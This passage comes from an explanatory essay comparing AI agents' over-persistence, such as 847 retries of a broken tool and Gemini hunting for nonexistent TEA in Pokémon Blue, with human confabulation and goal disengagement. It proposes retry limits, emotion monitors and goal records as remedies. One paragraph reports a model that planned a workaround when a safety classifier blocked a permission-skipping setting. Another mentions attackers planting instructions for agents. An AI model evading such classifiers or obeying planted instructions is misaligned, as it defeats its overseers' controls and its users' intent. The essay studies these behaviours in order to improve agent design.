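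An error signal might work better if it told the model that no attempt with the tool can succeed, because a message that one attempt failed leaves open the possibility that the next will work. The model had to infer that the tool could not work from repeated empty replies, but a harness that can detect the fault could say so outright. In Ye's card-sorting test for agents, a clearer error message made almost no difference, but it described the failed tool as *temporarily* unavailable, which leaves a reason to try again.

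An experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers could resume three copies of the broken-tool transcript from the twentieth attempt. In one, they would tell the model that the tool will not recover. In another, they would add "frustrated" activity, and they would leave the third unchanged. If only the message shortened the run, the model had lacked information about the tool. If the added activity shortened it, a stronger internal signal would have helped. If neither did, the problem would more likely lie in how the model values the goal or in a trained tendency to retry after failure.

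### Retry limits and response prevention

A *retry limit* is a rule in the harness that blocks further attempts, or ends the run, after a set number of failures. Like response prevention, it blocks the repeated action without requiring a stronger error signal. Anthropic mentions no such limit in the broken-tool transcript, and any limit in force must have allowed at least 847 attempts.

An outside block can change what Mythos Preview does within a session. In one case, the model tried to put a setting that skips permission checks into a script, and a safety classifier (a program that screens the model's actions) blocked it. The model acknowledged that the block was appropriate but immediately planned a way around it. When the classifier blocked the workaround too, the model stopped trying and wrote a script without the setting. This is only one case, and the model might have found a way past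 the classifier if it had kept trying.

The effect of a retry limit depends on what the harness counts. The AI safety institutes' joint test counted an action as repetitive after three identical calls in a row. A limit based on that definition could easily have missed the 847 attempts, because the model kept changing its commands. A limit on consecutive empty replies would have caught them. Neither limit would have caught the 56 attempts at the inequality if the model made them all in its reasoning, without calling a tool. The harness would then have needed a cap on the length of the reasoning or a second program to read it.

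Emotion readings could serve as another trigger. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the work on Sonnet 4.5, suggests that a spike in desperation or panic could prompt closer checks of a model's outputs. Anthropic has already used signs of negative emotion to find badly framed tasks in training. With the broken tool, a threshold on "frustrated" activity might have paused the run after about a dozen commands. But in the inequality transcript, "desperate" activity fell just as the model began its 56 rounds, so a monitor tracking only that activity could have missed most of the repetition.

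After response prevention, a patient's urge may be weaker the next time, but a retry limit leaves the weights unchanged, so the agent will start its next run with the same tendency to persist.

Training could come closer to the therapy. Developers could give a model broken tools and unprovable problems, and reward it for reporting the obstacle after a reasonable number of attempts. They would also need to include hard but solvable tasks, or the model might learn to give up too early. Anthropic similarly suggests teaching models not to associate failed software tests with desperation. It warns against merely training them to suppress emotional expression, because the internal activity behind it might continue and the models might learn to conceal it.

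Developers could then test the trained model on a kind of broken tool not used in training and repeat the emotion readings. If the model stopped sooner while its "frustrated" activity stayed just as high, the result would resemble that of the treated children, whose symptoms improved while their error signals remained large.

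## Acting on an outdated goal: confabulating patients and Gemini's game notes

Some patients with brain damage act on old memories. A patient may try to leave the hospital to feed a baby who grew up decades ago. In 2025 an AI agent playing a video game spent many hours looking for an item that exists only in later versions of the game. In both cases the behaviour would have made sense if the information behind it had been correct.

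### Patients who act on old memories

Confabulation means producing false memories without intending to deceive. Often it affects only what patients say, but in *spontaneous confabulation* they also act on their stories. Schnider (2003) describes a 58-year-old woman, hospitalized after an artery in her brain burst, who was convinced that she was at home and had to feed her baby, who was actually over 30. A tax accountant walked out of the hospital because he thought a taxi was waiting to take him to a meeting with the county's financial director. A dentist repeatedly left because he believed that patients were waiting at his clinic.

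These stories nearly always contain pieces of the patient's real past, and contrary evidence does little to change them. One patient in Berne kept insisting he was in Bordeaux, even after agreeing that the view from the window didn't look like it.

Poor memory alone does not explain this, since many people with severe amnesia never confabulate. Confabulating patients don't seem to be covering up gaps in their memory either. When asked about people who do not exist, such as "Princess Lolita", they are no more likely than other amnesic patients to make up an answer.

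### Was the picture in this run or the last one?

In *The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations*, Schnider, von Däniken and Gutbrod (1996) studied 16 amnesic patients with a picture test. In the first run, people see a long series of pictures and say which ones have already appeared. Any picture that looks familiar must be a repeat. An hour later they see the same pictures in a different order, and have to disregard the first run and report only repeats within the second. Now every picture is familiar, so they have to sense whether they saw it a few minutes ago or only in the earlier run.

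Healthy people and the other amnesic patients did about as well as before. The spontaneous confabulators did much worse, and each had a larger rise in false alarms than anyone in the other groups.

New pictures might leave too weak a trace in these patients to compete with old ones, or old memories might stay active when the brain should suppress them. Schnider and Ptak (1999), in *Spontaneous confabulators fail to suppress currently irrelevant memory traces*, tested both possibilities with four runs, separated by breaks of one, five and 30 minutes. They compared six spontaneous confabulators with 12 patients who had similar amnesia, according to Relias Media's *A Mechanism of Confabulation Revealed*. Weak new traces should have made the confabulators miss more of the 28 genuine repeats in each run, but they found about as many as the other patients. Their false alarms, though, rose steeply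 from run to run, even after the 30-minute break. Old memories had stayed too active, whereas most theories of intruding words in aphasia attribute the error to weak activation of the new word.

Schnider proposes that a healthy brain checks each memory as it comes to mind and suppresses those that don't belong to the present, a process Schnider calls *reality filtering*. When healthy people see a picture that is familiar but new to the current run, their brain response stands out after 200 to 300 milliseconds, before the signals linked to recognising a picture, which come at about 400 to 600 milliseconds. If the filter works this early, patients without it would experience an old memory as current from the start, which may be why arguing with them achieves so little.

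The patients' injuries overlap most at the back of the orbitofrontal cortex, near the midline, and injuries elsewhere are in areas directly connected with it. Healthy people activate the same region in repeat runs of the picture test. In monkeys, this region contains many cells that fire when an expected reward fails to arrive. *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (Schnider, 2013) proposes that the human brain uses the same signal to mark a memory as irrelevant to the present. In a reversal test that supports this link, amnesic patients had to predict which of two faces would have a target on its nose. Confabulators learned this as well as the other patients did, but had more trouble switching faces when the target stopped appearing where they expected it.

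The exact site is less certain, because injuries in patients can also cut fibres passing through the area, and damage to such fibres probably caused the reversal errors in Rudebeck and colleagues' macaques. Only a minority of people with this kind of injury develop lasting confusion, and most of them recover. Seven of the eight spontaneous confabulators followed by Schnider's group stopped confabulating, some within weeks and others after as long as a year. They stopped when their performance on the picture test recovered, whether or not their other mental abilities improved.

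Other researchers place the fault in a later step, when patients should check the content of what they recall and reject what doesn't fit. In 2006 Gilboa and colleagues described confabulating patients who failed the picture test and also had trouble telling closely similar items apart, which a confusion of past and present would not explain. Schnider replies that the two tests produce different brain responses, so some patients may have both faults. Most of the evidence for the filter comes from Schnider's own group, and the picture test may predict confusion poorly among patients selected for having the same disease. Under both accounts, though, the patient wrongly accepts the memory as current, and leaving to feed the baby is a sensible response to that belief.

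### How Gemini came to look for tea

Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes Gemini 2.5 Pro playing Pokémon Blue, a game about collecting creatures and training them for battles. Joel Zhang, a developer with no connection to Google, built the harness and streamed the playthrough online. Gemini finished the game on 2 May 2025, after 813 hours.

The harness turned the state of the game into text, and Gemini replied with button presses. Every 100 turns, a summary replaced the record of Gemini's actions, and every 1,000 turns the harness condensed the summaries. Gemini also kept a list with a primary, a secondary and a tertiary goal, along with lesser ones such as contingency plans. Every 25 turns, another copy of Gemini read the same context, criticised the play and tried to point out mistaken claims. In *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), Zhang explains that this critic also suggested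 what to do next. Its suggestions came from Gemini's training and could often be wrong.

In Pokémon Blue, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player buys a drink from a vending machine and gives it to him. In the remakes FireRed and LeafGreen, the guard instead wants TEA, an item that does not exist in the original. Several times, Gemini concluded that it needed the TEA, and it spent "many, many hours" looking for it or trying to give it to the guard.

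Google attributes fixations like this to the way the agent set goals and to the critic. It calls it "context poisoning" when false information gets into many parts of the context, including the goals and the summary. Breunig (2025), in *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building*, uses the tea as an example of a false item that could enter the goal list and leave the model fixated on an impossible goal. Google does not explicitly say that the tea was on the list.

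The harness probably made such an error harder to notice. When the model first wrote that it needed tea, the recent record would have shown that nobody in the game had mentioned any. Within 100 turns a summary replaced that record, and the summary could include the claim without any sign of where it came from. The critic was a poor safeguard because it had the same training as the model and read the same context.

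Google says these errors could often take "a very long time to undo", but gives no figure. They also led to some strange plans. In one, the model planned to go into a house and come back out in case a guard had moved by then. In another, it let all its creatures faint so that the game would move it out of a place it could have left on foot.

### What helped, and how later models compare

For a second run, Zhang told the model to play as a complete newcomer and ignore what it knew about the game's events and items. Google reports that this seems to have worked at least partly, since the model avoided several of the earlier false beliefs. The instruction may also have kept it from using correct knowledge in a few critical places. The second run took 406.5 hours, half as long as the first. This is weak evidence that the instruction helped, because Zhang had improved the harness during the first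 run and the second run used a newer version of the model.

Such an instruction can't remove what a model has learned. In July 2026 the blogger qingze tried to repeat a Pokémon run that Anthropic had publicised, giving Claude Fable 5 only screenshots of FireRed and its own notes. The prompt told the model not to rely on its memory of Pokémon games, but it wrote down an errand involving "Oak's Parcel" 141 turns before the game introduced the item. The knowledge was correct this time and helped the model play. The guard also does want tea in FireRed, which Anthropic reports Fable 5 finished from screenshots alone.

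Later models play much better than the one that searched for tea. Zhang raced Gemini 3 Pro against Gemini 2.5 Pro in another game, Pokémon Crystal. The newer model had won all 16 badges, which mark a player's progress, and beaten the final opponents when the older one had four badges, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with “Operation Zombie Phoenix”*. Most other comparisons are less fair. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 173-hour completion by Gemini 3 Pro and a 6,470-step one by GPT-5, but points out that such runs used different games and harnesses, so no one can tell how much of the success was due to the model.

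Later models also keep better notes. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* compares two of its models after 14,000 steps of a Pokémon game. Claude Sonnet 3.5 had written 31 files, including two near-duplicates about caterpillar creatures, and was still in the second town. Claude Opus 4.6 had ten organised files, including a list of lessons from its failures, and had won three badges. None of these comparisons counts false goals, so faster progress doesn't show that newer models write fewer of them.

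A false note can still stop a weaker model completely. In one of qingze's earlier runs, a small model wrote "All movement directions fail" in its notes and relied on that note over the screen for more than 1,800 turns, until qingze abandoned the run. The prompt for Fable 5 therefore described its notes as past guesses and instructed it to take an action to test any claim that it was stuck.

### The same mistake in two places

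Gemini's search for tea was task-fixation but not strictly perseveration, because tea was never the right goal in Pokémon Blue. In other ways, the search resembles the patients' behaviour quite closely.

| | Patient who wants to feed her baby | Gemini looking for tea |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the idea | A real period in her life | A real item in later versions of the game |
| Why it seems to apply now | Her brain does not mark the memory as past | The model applies it to the wrong game, and the notes can then present it as an open task |
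| What follows | She tries to leave the hospital | It searches for tea and goes back to the guard |
| Effect of contrary evidence | She may be surprised, but the belief stays | The goal stays, since the tea could be somewhere else |
| What others can correct | Very little, until her brain recovers | The notes, at any time |

Both errors can also reinforce themselves. According to Schnider, patients store unfiltered thoughts as if they were real events, and may later remember something they only talked about as something that happened. Similarly, a guess in Gemini's summaries could look like an established fact after a few rounds of condensing.

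The two cases differ mainly in where the fault persists. The woman's memory of her baby is accurate, and nobody would want to erase it. She has trouble sorting memories, which can affect anything she recalls. Gemini made a similar sorting error when it applied knowledge of a remake to the original game. After that, a false entry in its notes could keep the search going even if the model never made the error again.

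*PokéAI* (2025) describes a pilot test in which the researchers planted a memory of a level 5 Squirtle, one of the game's creatures, losing to a level 8 Pikachu. They then put the agent's level 6 Squirtle against a level 9 Pikachu. The agent retrieved the memory, reasoned that the situations were alike and ran away. It might have fled from a stronger opponent anyway, but its reasoning referred to the planted defeat.

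Even an ideal reasoner can persist for a long time with a false entry. Suppose it starts with a probability p that the tea exists, and thinks the tea is equally likely to be anywhere in the game. After it has searched a fraction f of the game without success, the probability should be

P = p · (1 − f) / (1 − p · f)

If the agent trusts its notes and starts at p = 0.95, p is still 0.90 after it has searched half the game. It doesn't fall below one half until the agent has searched about 95% of the game. If the agent had written in the entry that the tea came from memory and that nobody in the game had mentioned it, p might have started at 0.5. Searching half the game would then lower p to 0.33.

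### Correcting the record

Gemini could already come up with new approaches. It once got stuck on a road where the harness pressed buttons too slowly for the normal way out to work. After trying various methods for four hours, it found that one of its creatures could fly it to a town. Training it to change course more readily would mostly have given it new places to look for the tea.

Training Gemini to drop goals sooner would have had a downside too. After losing to one opponent, it spent more than 24 hours training two creatures for a rematch, and won. The rematch was a real goal and the tea was not, but the two efforts may have looked much the same from inside the run, since each was a long series of steps towards a goal on the list.

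The harness could record, with each goal, the turn on which the model wrote it, the evidence for it and a condition that would show it was finished. For the tea goal, the evidence field would have contained "memory of Pokémon games" and no message from the game. The turn number helps with goals that really are outdated, because once the guard has let the player through, the harness can close any older entry about getting past the guard.

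The evidence has to come from the game, because a second copy of the model may have the same false memory, as Gemini's critic did, and rereading the notes only makes them seem better supported. A coding agent could similarly check whether the user's request is still open before continuing to work on it.

Removing a false goal also means finding all its copies. Willison (2025) quotes a forum user who gets rid of bad context by having a model summarise its work and starting a fresh instance from the summary. That removes dead ends, but if the summary mentions the tea, the new instance will look for it too. Deleting every copy may not be enough, because the model could generate the goal again from its training. In Gumaan's small models, describing a failed call worked better than deleting it. A correction such as "this version has no tea, and the guard accepts a drink from the vending machine"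 might therefore work better than just deleting the goal.

Schnider similarly recommends that staff tell patients about their hospitalisation but not constantly correct their false ideas. The woman accepts more easily that someone has already fed her baby than that the baby is over 30, and the accountant accepts more easily that his meeting has been postponed than that he has brain damage. These answers let patients stop pursuing the goal without giving up the false belief. A memory booklet with the facts might help, but many patients fail to use it when deciding what to do. An agent's harness can put the corrected notes into the context on every turn, although the model may still give them too little weight.

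Google reports no test of these edits. Researchers could test them in a harness that lets them change one part of an agent's memory and keep the rest the same. *AgenticSTS* (Cheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a harness for a game-playing agent. The agent won three games out of ten without stored strategy advice and six out of ten with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A study of false goals would need many more games, with the same false goal planted in each.

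### Deleting a goal that still matters

A harness that removes outdated goals can also remove one that is still needed. Gemini needed a move called FLASH to light up dark caves. In one run, it had to catch ten creatures, return to the man who gives the move away, and teach it to a suitable creature. A program checking the list for irrelevant goals might have deleted "catch ten creatures" because it has no obvious connection to the caves. A rule against any item that the game hasn't yet shown would have removed the tea, but it might also have removed correct knowledge about FLASH.

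Age is also a poor reason to delete an entry. A user may tell an agent once, at the start, never to email customers. That instruction is never finished, and the agent's later work may not mention it. *$ claude --dangerously-skip-permissions*, a set of slides for users of Anthropic's coding agent, lists constraints mentioned only once among the things that automatic summaries lose. Slides are weak evidence, but the risk is easy to see. Anthropic sometimes clears an agent's context completely and starts a new agent with a handoff note. The note has to contain enough for the new agent to continue, and any goal it leaves out is lost even though nobody decided to delete it.

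Goals that the user set need more protection than goals that the agent made up. The harness could let the agent close its own goals when the evidence supports it, but require the user's agreement before removing a goal that the user set. It could also move closed goals to an archive, so that a mistaken deletion can be reversed. The archive would have to stay out of the text that the model reads on every turn, because otherwise closed goals such as the tea would return to its context.

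## Giving up an unreachable goal: when people and agents should quit

If Gemini had followed a rule of quitting after a few hours of failure, it would have avoided most of its search for tea, but it would also have given up before the rematch it won. Before we call persistence a fault, we need to know how long it was reasonable to go on.

### How people let go

In 1975 the psychologist Eric Klinger described what typically happens when people can't get something they have been striving for. At first they try harder. If that fails, they become frustrated and sometimes aggressive, then give up and feel low, and eventually recover and take an interest in other things. On this account, it is normal to try harder after a failure and to feel low for a while on the way to letting go.

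Letting go may be easier when there is something else to do. *You have to let go sometimes*, a review of the research, cites an experiment by Aspinwall and Richter in which people worked on unsolvable anagrams. Optimistic people and those with a strong sense of control gave up sooner than others if they had another task to turn to.

Carsten Wrosch and colleagues treat letting go of a goal and taking up a new one as separate abilities. *Individual differences in goal adjustment* explains that, in their theory, letting go spares people further failure and frees their time and energy, while a new goal gives their life meaning. If the abilities are separate, they should relate differently to wellbeing.

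*A meta-analytic review and conceptual model of the antecedents and outcomes* (Riddell, Sedikides and colleagues, 2025) combined 235 studies of how people adjust their goals. The table shows average correlations, where 0 means no link and 1 or −1 means a perfect link.

| | Letting go | Taking up a new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing, such as life satisfaction | −0.03* | 0.26 |
| Distress, such as depression and anxiety | −0.12 | −0.21 |
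| Progress with goals | −0.13 | 0.10* |
| Impaired physical or social functioning | 0.16 | −0.15* |

(An asterisk marks a correlation that was not statistically significant.)

People who let go of goals easily were slightly less distressed but no happier, and they functioned a little worse. People who readily took up new goals were happier and less distressed. All these links are weak. The strongest, a correlation of 0.26, accounts for about 7% of the variation in wellbeing between people.

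Most of the data come from questionnaires about how easily people usually give up or replace goals. Only about 36% of the studies followed people over time or ran an experiment, so wellbeing may make it easier to find new goals, rather than the other way round. Riddell and colleagues rate the evidence as low to moderate, partly because results varied widely and studies that found nothing may have gone unpublished.

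The questionnaires may also fail to measure what people do. *Long-term effects of goal disturbance and adjustment on well-being in cancer patients* reports that patients who scored higher on letting go when questioned soon after diagnosis made slightly fewer adjustments to their goals during treatment (a correlation of −0.17).

Riddell and colleagues found that negative feedback about whether a goal was suitable was associated with more letting go (0.45), while general negative feedback was associated with less (−0.66). The first figure rests on three studies and the second on two, so both could easily change. The results fit the suggestion that an agent with a broken tool needs to learn that the tool won't recover, not just that another attempt has failed.

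### Staying with a goal for too long

Researchers can test whether people give up at the right time by using a game in which that time can be calculated, which a questionnaire can't do. In *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention*, Holton, Grohn and colleagues (2024) had people fill fishing nets with crabs, octopuses or fish. On each turn, the game offered some quantity of each animal. A net could hold only one kind, so anyone who switched lost what was already in it, and only a full net earned a reward. The offers drifted from turn to turn, and each had a 10% chance of a large jump. Switching could therefore become worthwhile because the current animal became scarce or because another became plentiful.

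The researchers compared people's choices with a model that simulated future offers and picked the animal likely to fill the net soonest. The 30 healthy volunteers tended to stay with their animal for too long, especially when the net was fuller. The model already took the contents of the net into account, so a reasonable reluctance to lose them can't explain why people stayed longer than the model did.

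As the net filled, people's choices became less sensitive to all offers, especially those for the other animals. In a separate memory task between choices, people located the symbol for their current animal more accurately than the symbols for the others. Those with a larger gap in accuracy persisted more in the game (a correlation of 0.50). Holton and colleagues conclude that people overpersist partly because a goal narrows their attention.

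Brain scans linked persistence to the *ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, a region low on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. Activity there tracked progress towards a full net, even between choices, and did so more strongly in people who persisted more. To test whether the region contributes to persistence, the researchers gave the game to 23 patients with damage in various parts of the brain. The four with damage at the site identified by the scans overpersisted less than both the other patients and healthy people of similar age.

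A whole-brain search for damage that reduced persistence identified the same region and five patients, including these four. The five filled their nets faster than the other patients and about as fast as healthy people, and their choices were no more random. Five patients are very few, but the result shows why "frontal damage causes perseveration" is too simple. Damage higher up in the frontal lobes made patients in Stuss and colleagues' study stick to old sorting rules, while damage in this region seems to make people more willing to drop a goal.

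In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) had five language models each play a text version of the game 40 times. In the table, a bias of 0 means leaving at the right time, and a positive bias means staying too long.

| | Bias towards staying | Nets filled | Best alternative chosen when leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
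| People | 3.17 | 38.6 | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 | 97% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 | 90% |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 | 94% |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 | 82% |

The fifth model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, left its first animal in only ten of its 40 runs, and only once in each, too rarely to calculate a bias. At the other extreme, Centaur, a model trained further on data from psychology experiments, switched so readily that it filled about half as many nets as people did. Qwen3 had nearly the same bias as people but filled fewer nets because it chose worse when it left. Gemini behaved much like people on all three measures, though it may have seen the published human data in training. Newer models have since replaced most of these, but the varied results show that language models have no common tendency to persist.

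### Fish that stop swimming

In 2019 Yu Mu and colleagues found cells in larval zebrafish that accumulate evidence that an action is failing and then stop it. A larva normally swims along with the moving scene around it, which keeps it in place in a current. The researchers held a larva still, left its tail free and projected moving stripes beneath it. At first, each swimming movement shifted the stripes as if the fish had moved forward. Then the researchers stopped the stripes from responding to its swimming. After repeated failures, the fish stopped swimming for a while.

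When a fish's attempt to swim fails, neurons that release noradrenaline, a chemical messenger, fire and act on *glia*, brain cells that are not neurons. Activity in the glia builds up over successive failures and eventually suppresses swimming. Disabling these glia made the fish less likely to give up, and activating them artificially made the fish stop. *Norepinephrine changes behavioral state through astroglial purinergic signaling*, a later study from the same line of research, uses the same test to trace how noradrenaline and glia stop the swimming.

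In OCD, the error signal is large but does not stop the behaviour. In the fish, failure signals add to a running total that affects behaviour. A language-model agent has a record of its failures in its context, but it may have no mechanism for deciding to stop based on how many there are.

*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) reports this problem in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, which correctly judged search results to be useless but kept searching. Giving them a running count of the useless results did not fix this, and only one model partly followed a stated rule for stopping. A rule in the harness worked by ending the search after a run of results that the model itself had judged useless. This rule does roughly the job of the glia. It can also end the search just before a source recovers, so the right length of run depends on the source.

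### When another try is no longer worth its cost

Deciding when to quit takes more than a count of failures. It also depends on how likely the task was to be solvable in the first place, how often a try succeeds if the task is solvable, what success is worth, and the time and resources each try takes.

Suppose that a task is solvable with a probability of 0.9. If it is, each try succeeds with a probability of 0.2, whatever happened on earlier tries. Success is worth 100 and each try costs 1. After n failures, the probability that the task is solvable is

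bₙ = (0.9 × 0.8ⁿ) / (0.9 × 0.8ⁿ + 0.1)

The first term, 0.9 × 0.8ⁿ, is the chance that the task is solvable but n tries have failed. The 0.1 is the chance that it was never solvable. The next try brings 100 with a probability of 0.2 × bₙ, so its average return is 20 × bₙ. It is worth making as long as this return exceeds its cost of 1, which is true when bₙ is above 0.05.

After ten failures, bₙ has fallen to 0.49, and another try is still worth nearly ten times its cost. After 20 failures, bₙ is 0.09, and a try is worth 1.9 times its cost. That ratio is barely above 1 after 23 failures and only 0.8 after 24, so it is then time to quit. Looking further ahead would not change this, because each later failure would make the next try worth even less.

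Someone who follows this rule will occasionally abandon a solvable task, because about one in 200 solvable tasks remains unsolved after 24 tries. Someone who quit after ten failures would abandon about one in nine. The right decision can therefore still lead a person or an agent to miss a success by quitting or to fail after continuing.

Someone who follows the same rule but has a wrong estimate can seem compulsive or seem to give up too easily. The table shows the effect of changing one estimate at a time.

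| Mistake | Failures before quitting |
|---|---|
| None | 24 |
| Thinks the task is 99% likely to be solvable | 34 |
| Is certain that the task is solvable | Never quits |
| Thinks each try has a 5% chance | 70 |
| Values success at 1,000 | 34 |
| Thinks that tries cost nothing | Never quits |
| Learns half as much from each failure | 47 |
| Learns nothing from failure | Never quits |
| Thinks the task is only 50% likely to be solvable | 14 |
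| Thinks each try has a 50% chance | 9 |

Several of these mistakes resemble those used to explain the human disorders. A confabulating patient is certain of something false. In Hogarth's account, a person with an addiction values the drug very highly. DeepSeek chose between planets as if it learned very little from each loss.

The row for a 5% chance may be surprising, because a lower chance of success on each try leads to almost three times as much persistence. If tries rarely succeed, a failure is only weak evidence that the task is unsolvable. But with a 1% chance, the first try would be worth just 0.9, so it would make no sense to start.

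High stakes alone explain only limited persistence. Making success ten times as valuable justifies only ten more tries, and even a success worth a billion would justify only 96 tries. A run like the 847 attempts with a broken tool therefore suggests a different mistake. For example, the model may have treated tries as free, or barely lowered its estimate of the chance of success as they failed.

People can also give up too soon. *Larval Zebrafish as a Model for Mechanistic Discovery in Mental Health* describes an experiment in which some people could stop an unpleasant noise by pressing a button and others could not. Those who had learned that the button was useless later did nothing about a noise they could have stopped. This is called *learned helplessness*. It is more common in people with depression, who are also more likely to attribute a result to chance when it depends on skill.

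Observing a long series of attempts doesn't reveal which of these mistakes an agent is making, but changing one input at a time can. If the agent stops sooner once each try carries a stated penalty, it had probably been acting as if tries had no downside. If no such change affects its behavior, a wrong estimate becomes an unlikely explanation, and a trained tendency to retry becomes a more likely one.

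Being able to ask for help changes when an agent should stop trying. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) mentions research that treats the decision to call in a person as a stopping problem of this kind. Suppose that handing the task over costs 10 and the person is sure to finish it. Handing over is always worth 90, so the agent gains only 10 more by succeeding on its own. Another try is worthwhile only while bₙ is above one half, and the agent should hand the task over after ten failures instead of quitting after 24.

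### Does past effort keep agents going?

Past failures should affect the decision whether to continue only as evidence about the chance of success. The money or time spent on them should not count, because it is gone whether or not the person continues. People often continue because of it anyway, which is known as the *sunk-cost effect*.

Studies that ask language models about imaginary projects give mixed evidence for this effect. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found no sign of it in the open model gpt-oss-120B, although mentioning an earlier investment makes people about 35 percentage points more likely to continue. *CogBias* (2026) cites an earlier study that did find models recommending that failing projects continue. A model's recommendation in a written scenario may also differ from what it does in the middle of its own work.

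*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) tested nine models on such work. Each agent had to answer a question by searching a small collection of invented documents. Before it started, Xiao and Yu inserted a record of ten searches into its context, as if the agent had made them. In one version the searches followed a trail that led nowhere, and in the other the record was equally long but the searches concerned unrelated documents. Xiao and Yu checked whether the agent found the productive trail within 12 more calls.

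The dead-end record reduced switching in eight of the nine models. Qwen3-Next switched in every run without a record, in 87% of runs with the unrelated record, and in 23.5% with the dead-end record. In seven other models, the dead-end record lowered switching by 4 to 17 percentage points compared with the unrelated record. It made no difference in MiniMax M2.5.

The content of the record seems to have held the agents back, whoever had produced it. This resembles a sunk-cost effect, which in people can be stronger when they feel responsible for the earlier decision. But Xiao and Yu described the same searches either as the agent's own or as a previous assistant's and found no detectable difference in any model, which suggests that sunk cost was not the cause. Arike and colleagues' trading agents likewise seemed to copy the pattern of their earlier replies, though the prompt may have contributed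 by telling them to continue from where they had left off.

### Stopping too late and stopping too early

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, measured both errors in coding agents. They took 102 software repairs that agents could normally make and interfered with the environment in twelve ways. Some faults, such as a read-only source folder, required outside help, while others went away if the agent tried again. For each lasting fault, the researchers defined what counted as enough evidence to stop. With the read-only folder, an agent had to have an edit refused and then either check who owned the file or try and fail to change the permissions.

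Agents typically had enough evidence after seven or eight of a possible 80 steps. Across eight models, 98.6% of the runs that needed outside help reached that point, so lack of information was rarely the problem. About a third still used all 80 steps.

Adding a tool for handing the task to a person cut the share of runs that ran out of steps from 34.0% to 6.7%. It also led agents to hand off a few tasks too early, when the fault would have cleared. Qwen3-Coder-30B seldom used the tool. Going by the calculation, one reason the tool worked for other models may be that it gave them a better option than continuing or failing.

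Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, instead asked nine models to judge before starting whether a task was possible. They made some tasks impossible by removing tools that every successful run had needed. The models went ahead with from 23.5% (GPT-5.5) to 73.9% (Qwen3.5-9B) of these. But a model that refused every task would score 0%, so a low score is good only if the model still attempts tasks it can do.

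Agents do sometimes quit too early. *The Danger of Overthinking* (Cuadron, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 4,018 runs in which 19 models tried to fix real software problems. Some agents ended the task because they had predicted the outcome, without running anything to check. The paper calls this premature disengagement. Other agents planned at length and did little, or issued several dependent actions at once without waiting for results.

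A language model scored each run from 0 to 10 for how much the agent relied on its own reasoning instead of feedback. Models with higher scores solved fewer problems. OpenAI's o1 solved 21.0% at its low reasoning setting, and 27.3% when the researchers ran it twice and kept the attempt with the lower score. That was close to the 29.1% it solved at its high setting, and it cost 57% as much. The score combines all three patterns, so we can't tell from it how much of the harm came from quitting early.

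Newer agents also stop with much of their budget unused. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) analyses two sets of long tasks. In one, AutoLab, agents ended 65.6% of runs themselves, after using a median of 32% of the budget. Stopping early is sensible if more work would achieve nothing, but these agents did not stop when progress stalled. They tended to stop just after submitting work, and that last submission was a new best only 26% of the time, compared with 47% for their other submissions.

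Agents may therefore stop too late and too early for the same reason, since they seem to respond more to whether they have produced a result than to whether further work would help. A coding agent that can't edit the file continues because it has nothing finished to submit, while an agent on an open-ended task stops early because it has something to submit almost at once. This is a guess that draws on two studies, and no one has tested it directly.

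Agents make similar mistakes within a task when they have to choose between a familiar option and a new one. In *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 13 models move around maps to find tasks and complete them in the right order. An *exploration error* was a pointless move when the agent needed to look at new squares, such as circling through squares it had already seen. An *exploitation error* was a pointless move when the agent needed to return to a task it had found and could now complete. Models that made more exploration errors succeeded much less often, while exploitation errors had almost no relation to success.

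The balance between trying new options and rechecking old ones varies by task and model. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) gave five models a limited number of noisy laboratory measurements to use on either new candidates or promising ones they had already measured. Three models used most of their measurements for rechecking, while another relied too heavily on single readings.

Showing the alternatives helped in both studies. Karim and Keon's models rechecked less when they were given a list of untried candidates. When Park and colleagues' harness kept track of the map and the tasks for the agent, GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 63% to 93%. Aspinwall and Richter's optimists also gave up sooner only when they had an alternative task. But a list probably helps a model by organising information, which isn't why a second task helps a person.

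Ending hopeless runs from outside the agent has the same trade-off. *AgentStop* (2026) describes a program that predicts from the first few steps whether an agent will fail. On one set of web questions, stopping the likely failures at the fifth step cut wasted energy by more than 20% and reduced the agent's performance by less than 5%. Stopping as early as possible could waste more energy, because it ended runs that would have succeeded.

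### Flexible agents can be easier to redirect

Anything that makes a goal easier to drop for good reasons may also make it easier to drop for bad ones. Psychologists call this the trade-off between stability and flexibility. The patients in Holton and colleagues' study benefited from weaker commitment because the fishing game rewards switching. But earlier studies cited in the paper found that damage to the same brain region makes people and monkeys worse at ignoring a distracting alternative.

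Attackers can distract an AI agent deliberately. They may plant an instruction in a web page or file, hoping the agent will follow it instead of the user's request. An agent trained to abandon its task whenever it reads a reason to would be an easy target. Developers could make it more persistent, but it might then also ignore a user who really had cancelled the task.

Xiao and Yu found some evidence that these weaknesses don't always occur together. Besides the dead-end records, they tested what happened when the user suggested a wrong answer and asked the agent to check it. GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the models least affected by dead ends, at 3.6 and 5.0 percentage points, but the wrong suggestion lowered their accuracy by more than 40 points. Claude Opus 5 showed the opposite pattern, as dead ends reduced its switching by 15 points but the wrong suggestion did not detectably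 lower its accuracy.

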